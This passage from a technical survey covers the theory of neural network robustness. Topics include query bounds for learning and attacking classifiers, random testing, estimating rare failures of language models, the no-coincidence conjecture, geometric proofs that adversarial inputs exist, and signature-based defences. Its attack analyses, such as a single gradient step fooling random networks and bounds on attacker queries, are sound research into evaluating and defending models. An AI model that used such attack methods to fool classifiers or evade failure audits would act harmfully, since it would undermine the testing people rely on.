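Real networks are not arbitrary Lipschitz functions, but knowing a network's architecture does not narrow the possibilities enough for a tester, as Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) prove in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*. In their setting, a learner knows that the unknown function is a ReLU network with d inputs, ℓ layers of width up to 3d, and bounded weights. The learner may choose each query based on earlier answers, may use randomness, and has unlimited computing power. The goal is to reproduce the network to within ε at every point of the cube.

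If no weight or constant exceeds c in size and ε is 1/1024, the learner needs at least

(2·c^ℓ·(3d)^(ℓ−2))^d

queries. For d = 3, c = 1 and ℓ = 3 this is only 5,832. For d = 15, c = 2 and ℓ = 7 it is about 10¹⁶⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. Depth and large weights raise the bound because they allow steeper, taller bumps.

The proof uses the adversary argument with bumps that such networks can produce. For randomised learners, Berner and colleagues lay out a grid with at least twice as many possible bumps as queries, so at least half of the bumps contain no query, wherever the queries fall. If the opponent picks a bump at random, the learner can't tell it from the zero function at least half the time. The worst-case output is therefore hard to estimate too, since it is 0 for the zero function and the bump's height for the bump.

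A grid search gives an upper bound, because limits on the weights also limit the Lipschitz constant. The two bounds are far apart in high dimensions, differing by a factor of about 10⁸³ for d = 15 and networks of width 45. Berner and colleagues suspect that neither is optimal.

The difficulty comes from requiring accuracy at every point. If a small mean squared error is enough, the number of samples need only grow polynomially with d, because a narrow bump hardly affects the average. Berner and colleagues trained 8,640 networks to imitate random ones with one or three inputs. In the hardest case with 100 samples, the largest error was 0.0027, about eleven times the average error, and it came from spikes between the samples.

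The theorem guarantees only that each learner fails on some network in the class, and Berner and colleagues leave open whether such failures are typical. Knowing more about the function can remove the problem. For example, values at m distinct points completely determine a polynomial in one variable that is known to have degree below m.

### How many queries an attack needs

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, consider an attacker who knows the data distribution, the true labels and the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power. Only the training sample and any random choices during training are secret. After q yes-or-no queries to the trained classifier, the attacker must commit to a rule that moves every possible input by at most ε in the 2-norm. The query complexity is the smallest q for which some attacker can, with probability 0.99, cause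 at least half as many errors as the best white-box attack.

Głuch and Urbanke modelled this setting on experiments in which attackers use queries to train a copy of the network, attack the copy, and apply the results to the original. The setting excludes attacks that make fresh queries for each image.

The main lower bound comes from counting. An attacker who asks q yes-or-no queries can receive at most 2^q different sequences of answers, and so chooses among at most 2^q rules. Suppose no rule works against more than a share s of the classifiers that training might produce. The attacker then succeeds with probability at most 2^q·s, so succeeding with probability 0.99 takes at least log₂(0.99/s) queries. If no rule works against more than one classifier in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries.

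The size of this bound depends on the learning algorithm. In one example, the two classes lie on parallel line segments of length m, and the learner has 2m training points. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training point, so its boundary depends on the local spacing of the points. An attacker who finds the boundary's shape in one place learns little about its shape elsewhere. Głuch and Urbanke prove that the number of queries must grow in proportion to m if the segments are far enough apart and the attacker has to come within a certain factor of the best attack. A classifier that separates the segments with a straight line gives far less protection. Two binary searches of ten queries each locate the line at both ends to within about a thousandth of the gap, however many training points there are.

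They also study a network whose units square their weighted sums, applied to two classes of points on concentric spheres in d dimensions. The network's decision boundary is an ellipsoid, which takes about d² numbers to describe, so they expect that an attack with about d² queries exists. They prove a lower bound proportional to d, but only for a simplified error region, a single cap of the sphere that points in a random direction. They conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack.

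Another of their theorems applies to any learning algorithm, including those for deep networks, and gives more protection to more accurate classifiers. If the classifier has ordinary error rate δ and the best attack succeeds on a fraction η of inputs, the attacker needs at least log₂(η/(3Cδ)) queries. This guarantee is weak because the bound grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks. For δ = 10⁻²⁰, η = 1/2 and C = 1, the bound is only 64 queries.

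The constant C must be large enough that, over the random choice of training sample, each point the attacker can reach has a probability of at most Cδ of being misclassified. If networks trained on different samples tend to err at the same points, C is very large and the bound becomes vacuous. Attacks that rely on a copy of the network exploit these shared errors.

### Random testing

Testing on random inputs avoids the huge numbers of queries in the adversary argument, but it only bounds the probability of failure and doesn't prove that no input fails. Let p be the probability that the network fails on an input from a given distribution. The chance that n independent inputs all pass is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 0.05 when n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p for small p because ln 20 is about 3. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand with 95% confidence takes 2,995 inputs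 that all pass, and ruling out one in a billion takes about three billion.

These numbers don't depend on the number of inputs, the slope of the function or the size of the network. Random testing puts a bound on how often the network fails, but it can't show that the network never fails. A network that fails on one input in ten billion has a 74% chance of passing three billion tests. The result also applies only to the distribution the samples came from, and an adversary doesn't have to draw inputs from it.

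Failure rates too small to measure can still matter. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that a deployed system may run on many more inputs than it was trained on, and that a change in the inputs can make a rare failure common. If a model handles a billion requests a day and fails on one in a billion, it fails about once a day, yet a test with a million samples would almost certainly find no failures. Plain sampling would also estimate probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰ both as 0.

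### Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

Wu and Hilton, then at the Alignment Research Center, tested methods for estimating such probabilities. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions that draw each token (a word or piece of a word) independently. A model "failed" if it ranked a particular token as the most likely to come next. They ran each model on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, to find tokens for which the true probability of failure was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method then had to estimate these probabilities using at most 65,536 runs.

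Importance sampling draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes a rare event more likely. It then weights each occurrence by the ratio of the input's original probability to its altered one, which makes the estimate correct on average. Suppose an event has probability one in a million under the original distribution and one in a hundred under the altered one. In 65,536 runs, the expected number of occurrences is about 655 with importance sampling and 0.07 with plain sampling. The average weight of an occurrence under importance sampling is 1/10,000.

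This method has to find inputs that cause the failure, so it doesn't work when the search is infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but we can easily estimate that output's probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the function as random.

Their second type of method therefore estimates the probability of the rare token without searching for failing inputs. It records the model's internal values just before the last step for each of the 65,536 runs, and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. Combining every first part with every second part gives about 4.3 billion artificial records, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the rare token. The method treats the two parts as independent, although uncorrelated quantities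 can still be dependent. In the experiments, importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by this recombination method and then plain sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, criticise how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Wu and Hilton's score is infinite when an estimate is 0. Because estimates were often 0, they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real auditor would not know. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite at 0 and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

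They also propose a new estimator that breaks a rare event into a sequence of more likely ones. Thirty steps that each have probability 1/2 have a joint probability of about one in a billion. At each step, the method keeps the internal values that come closest to producing the rare token, copies and slightly varies them, and raises the threshold. When over- and underestimates are penalized about equally, it outperforms recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly ties on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized much more, recombination can do better because it tends to overestimate. The new method relies on a fitted distribution of internal values, so its estimates are biased if the fit is poor.

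### Estimates from the weights alone

All these methods run the network on samples, but in a simple case the weights are enough. If a unit's weighted sum z has a standard normal distribution, the average of ReLU(z) is exactly 1/√(2π), about 0.399, while an estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. The probability that z exceeds 6 is about one in a billion, and a formula gives it without sampling.

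In deeper layers the sums are no longer exactly normal. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, track how they depart from normality. (This is Wilson Wu; Gabriel Wu co-wrote the earlier paper with Hilton.) Their method describes the values in each layer by their means, their covariances and a limited number of higher-order cumulants, which are zero for a normal distribution. It starts from normally distributed inputs, calculates how each layer changes these numbers, and uses the last layer's means as its estimate of the expected output.

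The proof covers networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers, and polynomials in place of ReLU. For sufficiently accurate estimates, the method needs less computation than sampling, and the savings factor is proportional to the network's width (the number of units per layer). Wu and colleagues also tested ReLU networks of width 256. With the same amount of computation as sampling, the best versions of their method had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

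For rare events, they compared the method with sampling using 5,695 runs, too few for sampling to measure probabilities much below 1 in 5,695. The method's relative error stayed under 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower, around two in a million.

None of this applies yet to trained networks, whose weights are far from random. Wu and colleagues expect that an estimator for trained networks would need information about the training process as well as the weights. Following a 2025 post by Eric Neyman and colleagues, they conjecture that with such information, a method that works from the weights can match any other estimation procedure. They call this bold because it would mean, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play.

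The earlier hardness proofs explain why some extra information is necessary. Suppose a network encodes a logical formula with 300 variables, and its input is a random corner of the cube. The probability of reaching the maximum possible score is 0 if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least 2⁻³⁰⁰ otherwise. Estimating this probability to within a factor of two would distinguish the two cases, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time program can guarantee such an estimate for every network.

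### The no-coincidence conjecture

An estimator might still work if extremely unlikely behaviour always had a reason that a program could check. Paul Christiano asked whether it does, and in 2025 Neyman stated a precise version of the claim, called the computational no-coincidence conjecture. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) describes the conjecture for random reversible circuits, which turn 3n bits into 3n bits without losing information. The unlikely behaviour is that no input ending in n zeros has an output ending in n zeros.

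There are 2²ⁿ inputs of this kind. If the outputs behaved like independent random strings, each would end in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so we would expect about 2ⁿ violations. The chance of no violations would be about e^(−2ⁿ), which for n = 10 is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time checker that accepts some explanation for every circuit with the property, but rejects every explanation for 99% of random circuits.

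Like verification, the problem is in coNP. Under the conjecture, there is also short evidence when the property holds. This evidence is weaker than a proof because the checker may accept false explanations for up to 1% of circuits, so the conjecture is compatible with the belief that NP and coNP differ. A proof of the conjecture might not provide a way to find the explanations.

Dunbar and Aaronson adapt the question to random neural networks, where the unlikely property is that no input in a given set makes every output negative. This version makes sense only if the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. They show that in deep and very wide networks the outputs are nearly independent exactly when the activation function (the function that each unit applies to its weighted sum) is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard normal input. ReLU doesn't meet this condition because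 its average is 1/√(2π), and the outputs of a random ReLU network become more alike as layers are added. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from each unit's output fixes this. The derivation uses an approximation that ignores some effects of finite width, and for most activation functions the width has to grow exponentially with depth.

The conjecture remains unproved. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists proving it as an open problem, along with finding better methods for estimating rare probabilities. Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, doubts that it is true. He suspects that when a random network has such an unlikely property, the reason is usually inscrutable. If he is right, a network could avoid every bad output and still have no short explanation that a checker could accept, even a checker with full access to the weights.

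## Geometric proofs that adversarial inputs exist in high dimension

Geometric proofs start from the distribution of the inputs and show that, for every classifier that sometimes errs, most inputs lie close to one of its errors. They rely on concentration of measure, the property of many high-dimensional spaces that most points lie close to any set whose probability is not negligible. The earlier proofs do not show that an ordinary classifier has adversarial inputs, because the hardness proofs build special networks and the query bounds let an opponent choose the function.

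### Strings of bits

Diochnos and colleagues prove such a result for uniformly random strings of n bits, with distance measured by the number of flipped bits. For n = 10,000, the number of 1s in a random string averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of √n/2 = 50. It could be anything from 0 to 10,000, but it almost always lies between 4,850 and 5,150.

Suppose a classifier errs on exactly the strings with at most 4,884 ones. This threshold is about 2.3 standard deviations below the average, so the error rate is about 1%. An adversary who may flip 117 bits, about 1.2% of the input, can turn 1s into 0s and push any string with up to 5,001 ones into the error region. This raises the risk from about 1% to just over 50%. With 234 flips, the adversary can start from any string with up to 5,118 ones, which covers 99% of all strings.

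This error region is a Hamming ball, the set of all strings within a given number of flips of some centre (here the all-zeros string). Lawrence Harper proved in 1966 that, among sets of the same probability, Hamming balls grow the least when we add every string within r flips. Such results are called isoperimetric inequalities, after the fact that a circle has the shortest boundary of any shape with a given area. No classifier with a 1% error rate can therefore be more robust to flips than the one above, and some are far less robust. For example, a classifier that errs whenever the first seven bits are all 1 has an error rate of only 1/128, but seven flips are enough to reach an error from any string.

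For large n, the number of flips that raises the risk from μ to μ′ is at most about

r = √n · (Φ⁻¹(μ′) − Φ⁻¹(μ)) / 2,

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability μ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and Φ⁻¹(1/2) is 0. Starting from a risk of 0.01, r is about 1.17√n for a final risk of one half and 2.34√n for 0.99.

| Number of bits n | Flips to reach risk 1/2 | Share of the input | Flips to reach risk 0.99 |
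|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37 | 3.7% | 74 |
| 10,000 | 117 | 1.2% | 234 |
| 100,000 | 370 | 0.37% | 740 |

The number of flips the adversary needs grows with n, but it shrinks as a fraction of the input. Making the classifier more accurate raises this number only slowly. The error rate would have to fall from one in a hundred to about one in 600,000 before the adversary needed 234 flips instead of 117 to reach a risk of one half.

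The theorem uses the error-region definition, so it has no consequences for a classifier that never errs. The parity example showed that even a perfect classifier can have high risk under the corrupted-instance definition.

The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the nearby error. An adversary who tries about 100 random strings can expect to hit an error, but the erroneous string will differ from the original in about 5,000 bits. About 10²⁷⁵ strings lie within 117 flips of the original, too many to try one by one. When the errors are the strings with few 1s, the adversary can reach one by changing 1s to 0s, but an error region can have a far less regular shape. Diochnos and colleagues leave open whether an efficient attack could match their bounds.

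### Points on a sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) had earlier proved a similar result for spheres in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also using the error-region definition. Their classifier must decide whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a concentric sphere of radius 1.3.

In 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere has a standard deviation of 1/√500, about 0.045, so most of the sphere's area lies close to any equator. A cap around one pole that contains 1% of the area extends to within a height of 0.104 above the equator. Of all sets with a given area, caps are on average the farthest from the sphere's points, just as Hamming balls are for bit strings. So for any classifier with error rate μ on this sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where n is the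 dimension.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new random points. They searched for errors using gradient steps that stayed on the sphere, and found them at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The theoretical upper limit on the average distance to an error is about 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million, so the network was not far from the best its accuracy allowed. Across 60 networks of three designs, the measured distances were always close to the limit for the observed error rate.

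High dimension alone does not force a classifier to have adversarial inputs. The network with squared units that Głuch and Urbanke later analysed has an ellipsoidal boundary, with one coefficient for each of its 500 axes. It has perfect accuracy exactly when all 500 coefficients lie between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. With 50 million training points, all the coefficients were in this range, so no adversarial input existed on either sphere. With a million points, 325 were outside it, although the estimated error rate was only about 10⁻²⁰. The network could still classify typical points correctly because the errors in its coefficients averaged out, but an adversary can move a point towards a single axis whose coefficient is outside the range.

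### From particular spaces to general ones

Mahloujifar and colleagues showed in 2018 that the argument doesn't need to identify the sets that grow least. Let α(b) be the largest probability that can remain outside a set of probability at least 1/2 after we add every point within distance b of it. If the classifier's error rate ε exceeds α(b), an adversary with budget b can raise the error-region risk above one half. The proof is by contradiction:

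1. Suppose that at most half of the inputs lie within b of an error, and let S be the set of all the others, so that S has probability at least 1/2.
2. By the definition of α, the points within b of S have probability at least 1 − α(b), which is more than 1 − ε.
3. The errors have probability ε, so at least one of them lies within b of a point in S.
4. But S contains only points that are farther than b from every error.

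Applying the same property again brings the risk close to 1. The argument covers many distributions, including the normal distribution, random permutations, and any list of independent values. For 10,000 independent values with arbitrary distributions, an inequality by Michel Talagrand implies that changing 231 of them, about twice the number for random bits, is enough to raise the risk from 0.01 to one half. However, independence is a strong assumption for images because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

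Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, allow dependent pixels but limit how densely a class can cluster. Let U be the highest density of a class on the cube [0,1]ⁿ, relative to a uniform distribution. They use the corrupted-instance definition and consider a class c to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random image from the class is then either misclassified already or within a 2-norm distance ε of an input with another predicted label, with probability at least

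1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

The inputs that the classifier assigns to other classes fill at least half of the cube. By an isoperimetric inequality, at most a fraction exp(−2πε²)/(2πε) of the cube is farther than ε from these inputs. Multiplying this fraction by U gives an upper bound on the share of class c's images that are farther than ε away. With U = 1 and ε = 1, at least 99.97% of the class's images are therefore within distance 1 of an input assigned to another class. This holds in any dimension n, although the cube's diagonal has length √n, which is 28 for a 784-pixel image.

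The theorem applies to every classifier, including the one that assigns the true labels. If no change of length 1 can alter the true label of any image in the class, the probability above must be 0, so U must be at least about 3,400. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee at that distance for a class whose true label is stable under small changes.

Realistic values of U are much larger still. For a class spread evenly over all 784-pixel images with no pixel brighter than 1/2, U is 2⁷⁸⁴, and the formula gives no guarantee for ε below about 9.3, a third of the diagonal. A classifier that picks this class whenever the average brightness is below 1/2 withstands changes of up to about 7 on typical images, so the large distance is correct here and not a weakness of the proof.

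The guarantee also depends on the norm. In the max-norm, with ε = 8/255, the formula above is negative even for U = 1. Shafahi and colleagues note that this weakness is not just an artefact of their method, and a classifier that uses only one pixel shows why. The images whose first pixel is darker than 1/2 fill half of the cube. Adding every image within 8/255 of them in the max-norm increases this share only to 53.1%, however many other pixels there are. Concentration on the cube therefore gives almost no guarantee for the allowed set that experimenters use most often.

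### Whether images are concentrated

Natural images fill a tiny part of the cube, and nobody has a formula for their distribution. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects that concentration proofs depend on most points of a high-dimensional region lying near its boundary, so the proofs fail if natural images all lie near the centre.

Shafahi and colleagues separate the effect of dimension from that of the data by enlarging handwritten digits from MNIST. They replace each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels, which multiplies the dimension by b² and the 2-norm of every image by b. The distance that fools every possible classifier also grows by exactly b, so adding redundant pixels doesn't change this distance relative to the norm of the images. The easy half of the proof shows that the distance grows by at least b. A classifier can average each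 block and apply the best classifier for small images, and the averaging shrinks any change by at least a factor of b.

Experiments by Shafahi and colleagues suggest that the complexity of the images matters more than their dimension. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers per image, were far more vulnerable than networks trained on enlarged digits, with 3,136. After training on adversarial inputs, the curves for digit classifiers widened in proportion to b, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifiers. They therefore suspected that these networks were near the theoretical limit.

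Direct measurements suggest the opposite. On the original digits, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that contains 1% of the images and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. The region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, oriented along a direction in which the digits vary most. An ordinary trained network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The data would therefore allow a classifier with a slightly higher error rate whose errors are about five times as far away on average.

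Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a general method in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. Among all regions with probability at least α, they look for the one whose ε-expansion (the region plus every point within ε of it) has the lowest probability, h. Robustness here means the probability that a random input has no error within ε. No classifier with an error rate of α or more can have robustness above 1 − h, a limit they call intrinsic robustness.

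The distribution is unknown and there are infinitely many candidate regions, so the method replaces the distribution with a sample of images and searches only simple regions. For the max-norm, a candidate region is everything outside T boxes, and for the 2-norm it is a union of T balls. If T grows slowly enough compared with the sample size, the lowest value found on the sample converges to the true h. A richer family of regions could overfit the sample, because a region might avoid the sampled images and still lie close to most other images.

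The convergence theorem assumes that the search finds the best region in the family, but the search program is heuristic and may miss it. Apart from sampling error, the error is mostly in one direction, because any region the program finds proves that one at least as good exists. In most settings, the estimates of intrinsic robustness were well above what the best trained networks had achieved.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, obtained better estimates with a simpler family of sets, half-spaces. They chose half-spaces because these grow least for a standard normal distribution in the 2-norm, and because a formula gives the exact distance from any image to a half-space. For CIFAR-10 and max-norm changes of up to 8/255, this raised the estimated lower bound on intrinsic robustness from about 82% to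 above 93%. They found a region that could be the error region of an imperfect classifier and that an adversary could reach from fewer than 7% of images. The method also needed about a tenth as much data to converge. They conclude that concentration is not the main cause of adversarial inputs on the image collections they tested.

I find no conflict between this conclusion and the theorems, which remain true for the distributions they cover.

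 The measurements concern real collections, for which no theorem had established concentration.

The 93% figure may still be too optimistic as a target, because the search can place the error region anywhere, whatever the labels of the images there. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that a limit that ignores labels is unrealistic for this reason. Both measurement papers also caution that a robust error region may exist even if no learning algorithm can produce a classifier that has it. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) reports the same gap between the estimated limits and trained networks, and the suggestion that other factors contribute to it.

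### Random networks

In another group of proofs, adversarial inputs arise from properties of the network rather than the data. Sébastien Bubeck, Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A Single Gradient Step Finds Adversarial Examples on Random Two-Layers Neural Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer and random weights. They use the prediction-change definition: the sign of the output is the predicted label, and the adversary succeeds by changing it.

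A calculation shows why this is easy. Suppose the input has d coordinates of typical size 1, so its length is about √d. Give each of k hidden units independent normal weights with variance 1/d, so that its weighted sum has a typical size of 1. The output adds the units with random signs and divides by √k:

f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ aⱼ·ReLU(wⱼ·x), where each aⱼ is +1 or −1.

The random signs mostly cancel, so the output's typical size is about 0.7. The gradient, the vector of the output's slopes in each input coordinate, is the sum of aⱼ·wⱼ/√k over the active units. About half of the units are active and each wⱼ has length about 1, so the gradient's length is also about 0.7. If the slope stays constant, a step of length 3 along the gradient changes the output by about 2.1, which is three times its typical size and almost always enough to reverse its sign. With d = 10,000, the input has length 100,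 so the step is 3% as long as the input.

The slope stays nearly constant because the step spreads its effect over all the units. With 10,000 units, the step changes each weighted sum by only about 0.05, so only one or two units in a hundred switch on or off. The network is therefore almost linear over the whole step. The proof makes this precise for networks with more units than inputs, as long as the number of units grows more slowly than exponentially in d. Amit Daniely and Hadas Shacham proved a related result for narrower networks in 2020. Peter Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extended this work in 2021 to random ReLU networks with any constant number of layers.

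Unlike the concentration theorems, this result gives a white-box adversary an efficient attack. It is consistent with the NP-hardness of verification because it concerns typical random networks, and the attack finds only a change of sign, not the worst-case output.

Random networks perform no useful task, and the theorems about trained networks need strong assumptions. Yunjuan Wang and colleagues proved in 2022 that one gradient step still finds an adversarial input after "lazy" training, in which a very wide network's weights stay close to their random starting values. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Gal Vardi, Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir, 2022) shows that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and nearly perpendicular training points, an idealised form of gradient descent leads to networks that small input changes can fool, even though more robust networks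 would classify the same training data correctly. In that setting the vulnerability comes from the training method, and this is consistent with the gap that the concentration measurements found. Neither theorem covers deep networks trained on photographs.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Mark Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, combine assumptions about the data with a count of the network's parameters. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n noisy training examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise should allow. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant L is then at least

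√(nd/p).

The simplest case has inputs of length about 1 and labels of +1 or −1 chosen by coin tosses, so fitting the labels means memorising noise. Concentration implies that a function with Lipschitz constant L typically varies by only about L/√d around its average. To match the labels, the function must differ from its average by at least 1 on about half of the examples. For a function fixed in advance, this happens with probability roughly e^(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent.

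Training searches over many functions, but p parameters of limited size and precision can produce only about e^p noticeably different ones, ignoring a logarithmic factor in the exponent. For at least one of them to fit the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p), which is the law.

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. If the constants and logarithms are left out, the law gives these values:

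| Parameters p | Lower bound on L |
|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 |
| 1 million | 6.9 |
| 47 million | 1 |

About n parameters can be enough to fit n labels, but a smooth fit needs about d times as many. For a network with one hidden layer of k units, the parameter count p is about kd, so the bound on the Lipschitz constant becomes √(n/k). Calculating this bound requires only n and k, whereas computing a particular network's Lipschitz constant is NP-hard.

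The label noise is essential, because if a smooth function with few parameters generated the labels, a small network could reproduce it exactly and stay smooth. The inputs must also come from a concentrated distribution or a mixture of a limited number of such distributions, which is again hard to establish for photographs. If images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, the relevant d may be much smaller than 784. The weights must be bounded, and small changes in them must not change the output abruptly. Otherwise, a single parameter with enough digits could encode all the labels.

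A large Lipschitz constant L means that the network is steep somewhere, but the steep part may be far from any real image or too short to change a label. A large p also doesn't ensure a small L, because training may still produce a steep function when a smooth one exists.

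## Cryptographic proofs about attackers and defenders with limited computation

The concentration proofs show that adversarial inputs exist, but not that anyone can find them in a reasonable time. Cryptography depends on problems whose solutions exist but take too long to find. Encryption with a short key protects a long message from everyone except someone who can try every key. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, ask whether classifiers can be secure in the same sense.

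The gap is absent for some data, such as random bit strings, where an attacker's limited computing power offers little protection. Saeed Mahloujifar and Mohammad Mahmoody had already found a polynomial-time attack for data with independent coordinates, when distance is the number of changed coordinates. The fraction of coordinates it changes approaches zero as inputs get longer.

### Attackers with limited time

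Garg and colleagues define robustness by a game, as cryptographers do:

1. A learner trains a classifier h on random examples.
2. The attacker receives a new example x with its label y, and may run h on other inputs and draw more examples.
3. The attacker returns some x′ within distance b of x, and wins if h gives x′ a label other than y.

This is the corrupted-instance criterion, except that h may also answer "tampered", in which case an attacker who altered x loses. The computational risk of h is the highest winning probability of any polynomial-time attacker, ignoring amounts that shrink faster than 1 over every polynomial.

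The construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret signing key can compute a short string, called a signature, for any message, and anyone with the matching verification key can check it. Without the secret key, signing a new message is infeasible, even for someone who has seen signatures on other messages.

Take any classifier h that an attacker can fool by flipping a few bits. In the new task, every input has three parts: the original x, a signature of x, and the verification key, written in an error-correcting code. Each input gets its own pair of keys. The new classifier decodes the key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid it outputs h(x), and otherwise it answers "tampered". An attacker could try three things:

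- A different valid signature for the same x leaves the answer unchanged.
- A changed x needs a new signature, which the attacker can't feasibly compute.
- A verification key of the attacker's own would solve that problem, but the code makes replacing the key cost more flips than the budget allows.

Suppose that five bit flips are enough to fool h, the signature has 256 bits, and the encoded key has a million bits and can still be decoded after 100,000 errors. An efficient attacker with 100,000 flips succeeds with probability at most slightly above h's ordinary error rate. An attacker with unlimited time can find a valid signature by trying all 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, so it needs at most 261 flips, five to fool h and up to 256 to write in the signature.

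A driverless car can't answer "tampered" to a road sign, so Garg and colleagues also built a task in which the classifier must always output 0 or 1. Inputs labelled 1 carry n copies of a valid signature, and inputs labelled 0 carry n copies of an invalid one. The classifier outputs 1 if at least one signature is valid. An attacker can't turn a 1 into a 0 without spoiling all n copies, which takes more changes than the attacker is allowed, but can turn a 0 into a 1 by forging a single signature. Efficient attackers almost never succeed, but an attacker with unlimited computation succeeds on every input labelled 0, which is half of all inputs. The result depends on how adversarial inputs are defined, because the error-region definition requires a true label, and an input with one valid signature among many invalid ones never occurs in the data and so has no true label.

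Both tasks are artificial. All the protection comes from signatures that the designers attached to the data, and photographs of animals don't have such signatures. A camera could sign its pictures, but it would also sign a picture of someone wearing a disguise. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the result could be seen as ad hoc, and they leave open whether image classifiers can have the same property. The result matters because it was the first proof that limits on the attacker's computation can help robust learning.

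If unlimited attackers beat a classifier h noticeably more often than efficient ones do, on data that a program can sample efficiently, then NP contains problems that are hard on average. This is a stronger statement than P ≠ NP. For a random example x with label y, the condition "x′ is within b of x, and h(x′) ≠ y" can be written as a logical formula whose solutions are adversarial inputs. These formulas therefore have solutions more often than any efficient program can find them. Garg and colleagues obtain the hard problems by combining many of these formulas into ones that almost always have a solution, which efficient programs almost never find.

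### Defenders with limited time

Training a robust classifier also takes computation. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable, and later added a fifth with Yin Tat Lee. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, treated the five as possible worlds and collected the tasks known to belong to each.

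| Possible reason | Task for which it holds |
|---|---|
| No robust classifier exists | Certain data generated from high-dimensional normal noise |
| Robust classifiers exist, but all are too slow to run | Labels that depend on a function no efficient program can compute |
| A fast one exists, but learning it takes many more examples | Two normal distributions in d dimensions, where ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning about √d |
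| Enough examples are available, but training takes too long | Labels that depend on a pseudorandom function |
| A practical method exists, but nobody has found it | None needed |

Bubeck and colleagues argue that a shortage of examples is an unlikely explanation. Suppose that one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate classifiers is perfectly robust. A candidate that an attacker can fool on more than 10% of inputs passes n random examples with probability below 0.9ⁿ. The chance that any such candidate passes 6,700 examples is below one in 100,000. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but testing the candidates one by one could take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ trials.

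This argument depends on the corrupted-instance criterion, under which one can tell from the training examples alone which candidates an attacker can fool. Gourdeau and colleagues proved their lower bound for monotone conjunctions under the error-region criterion, so the two results don't conflict.

Running time can be an obstacle to robust learning. Bubeck and colleagues prove this for statistical query algorithms, which learn only from approximate averages over the data. Most known learning methods, including gradient descent, are of this kind. In their task, the two classes are clearly separate only within a hidden subspace, and even there many of their moments (averages of powers and products of the coordinates) match those of a normal distribution, so averages reveal very little. A simple linear rule classifies ordinary inputs well, but robust learning takes exponentially many queries,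 even if the answers are exponentially precise. The proof needs no unproved assumption, but it doesn't cover other kinds of algorithm, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers.

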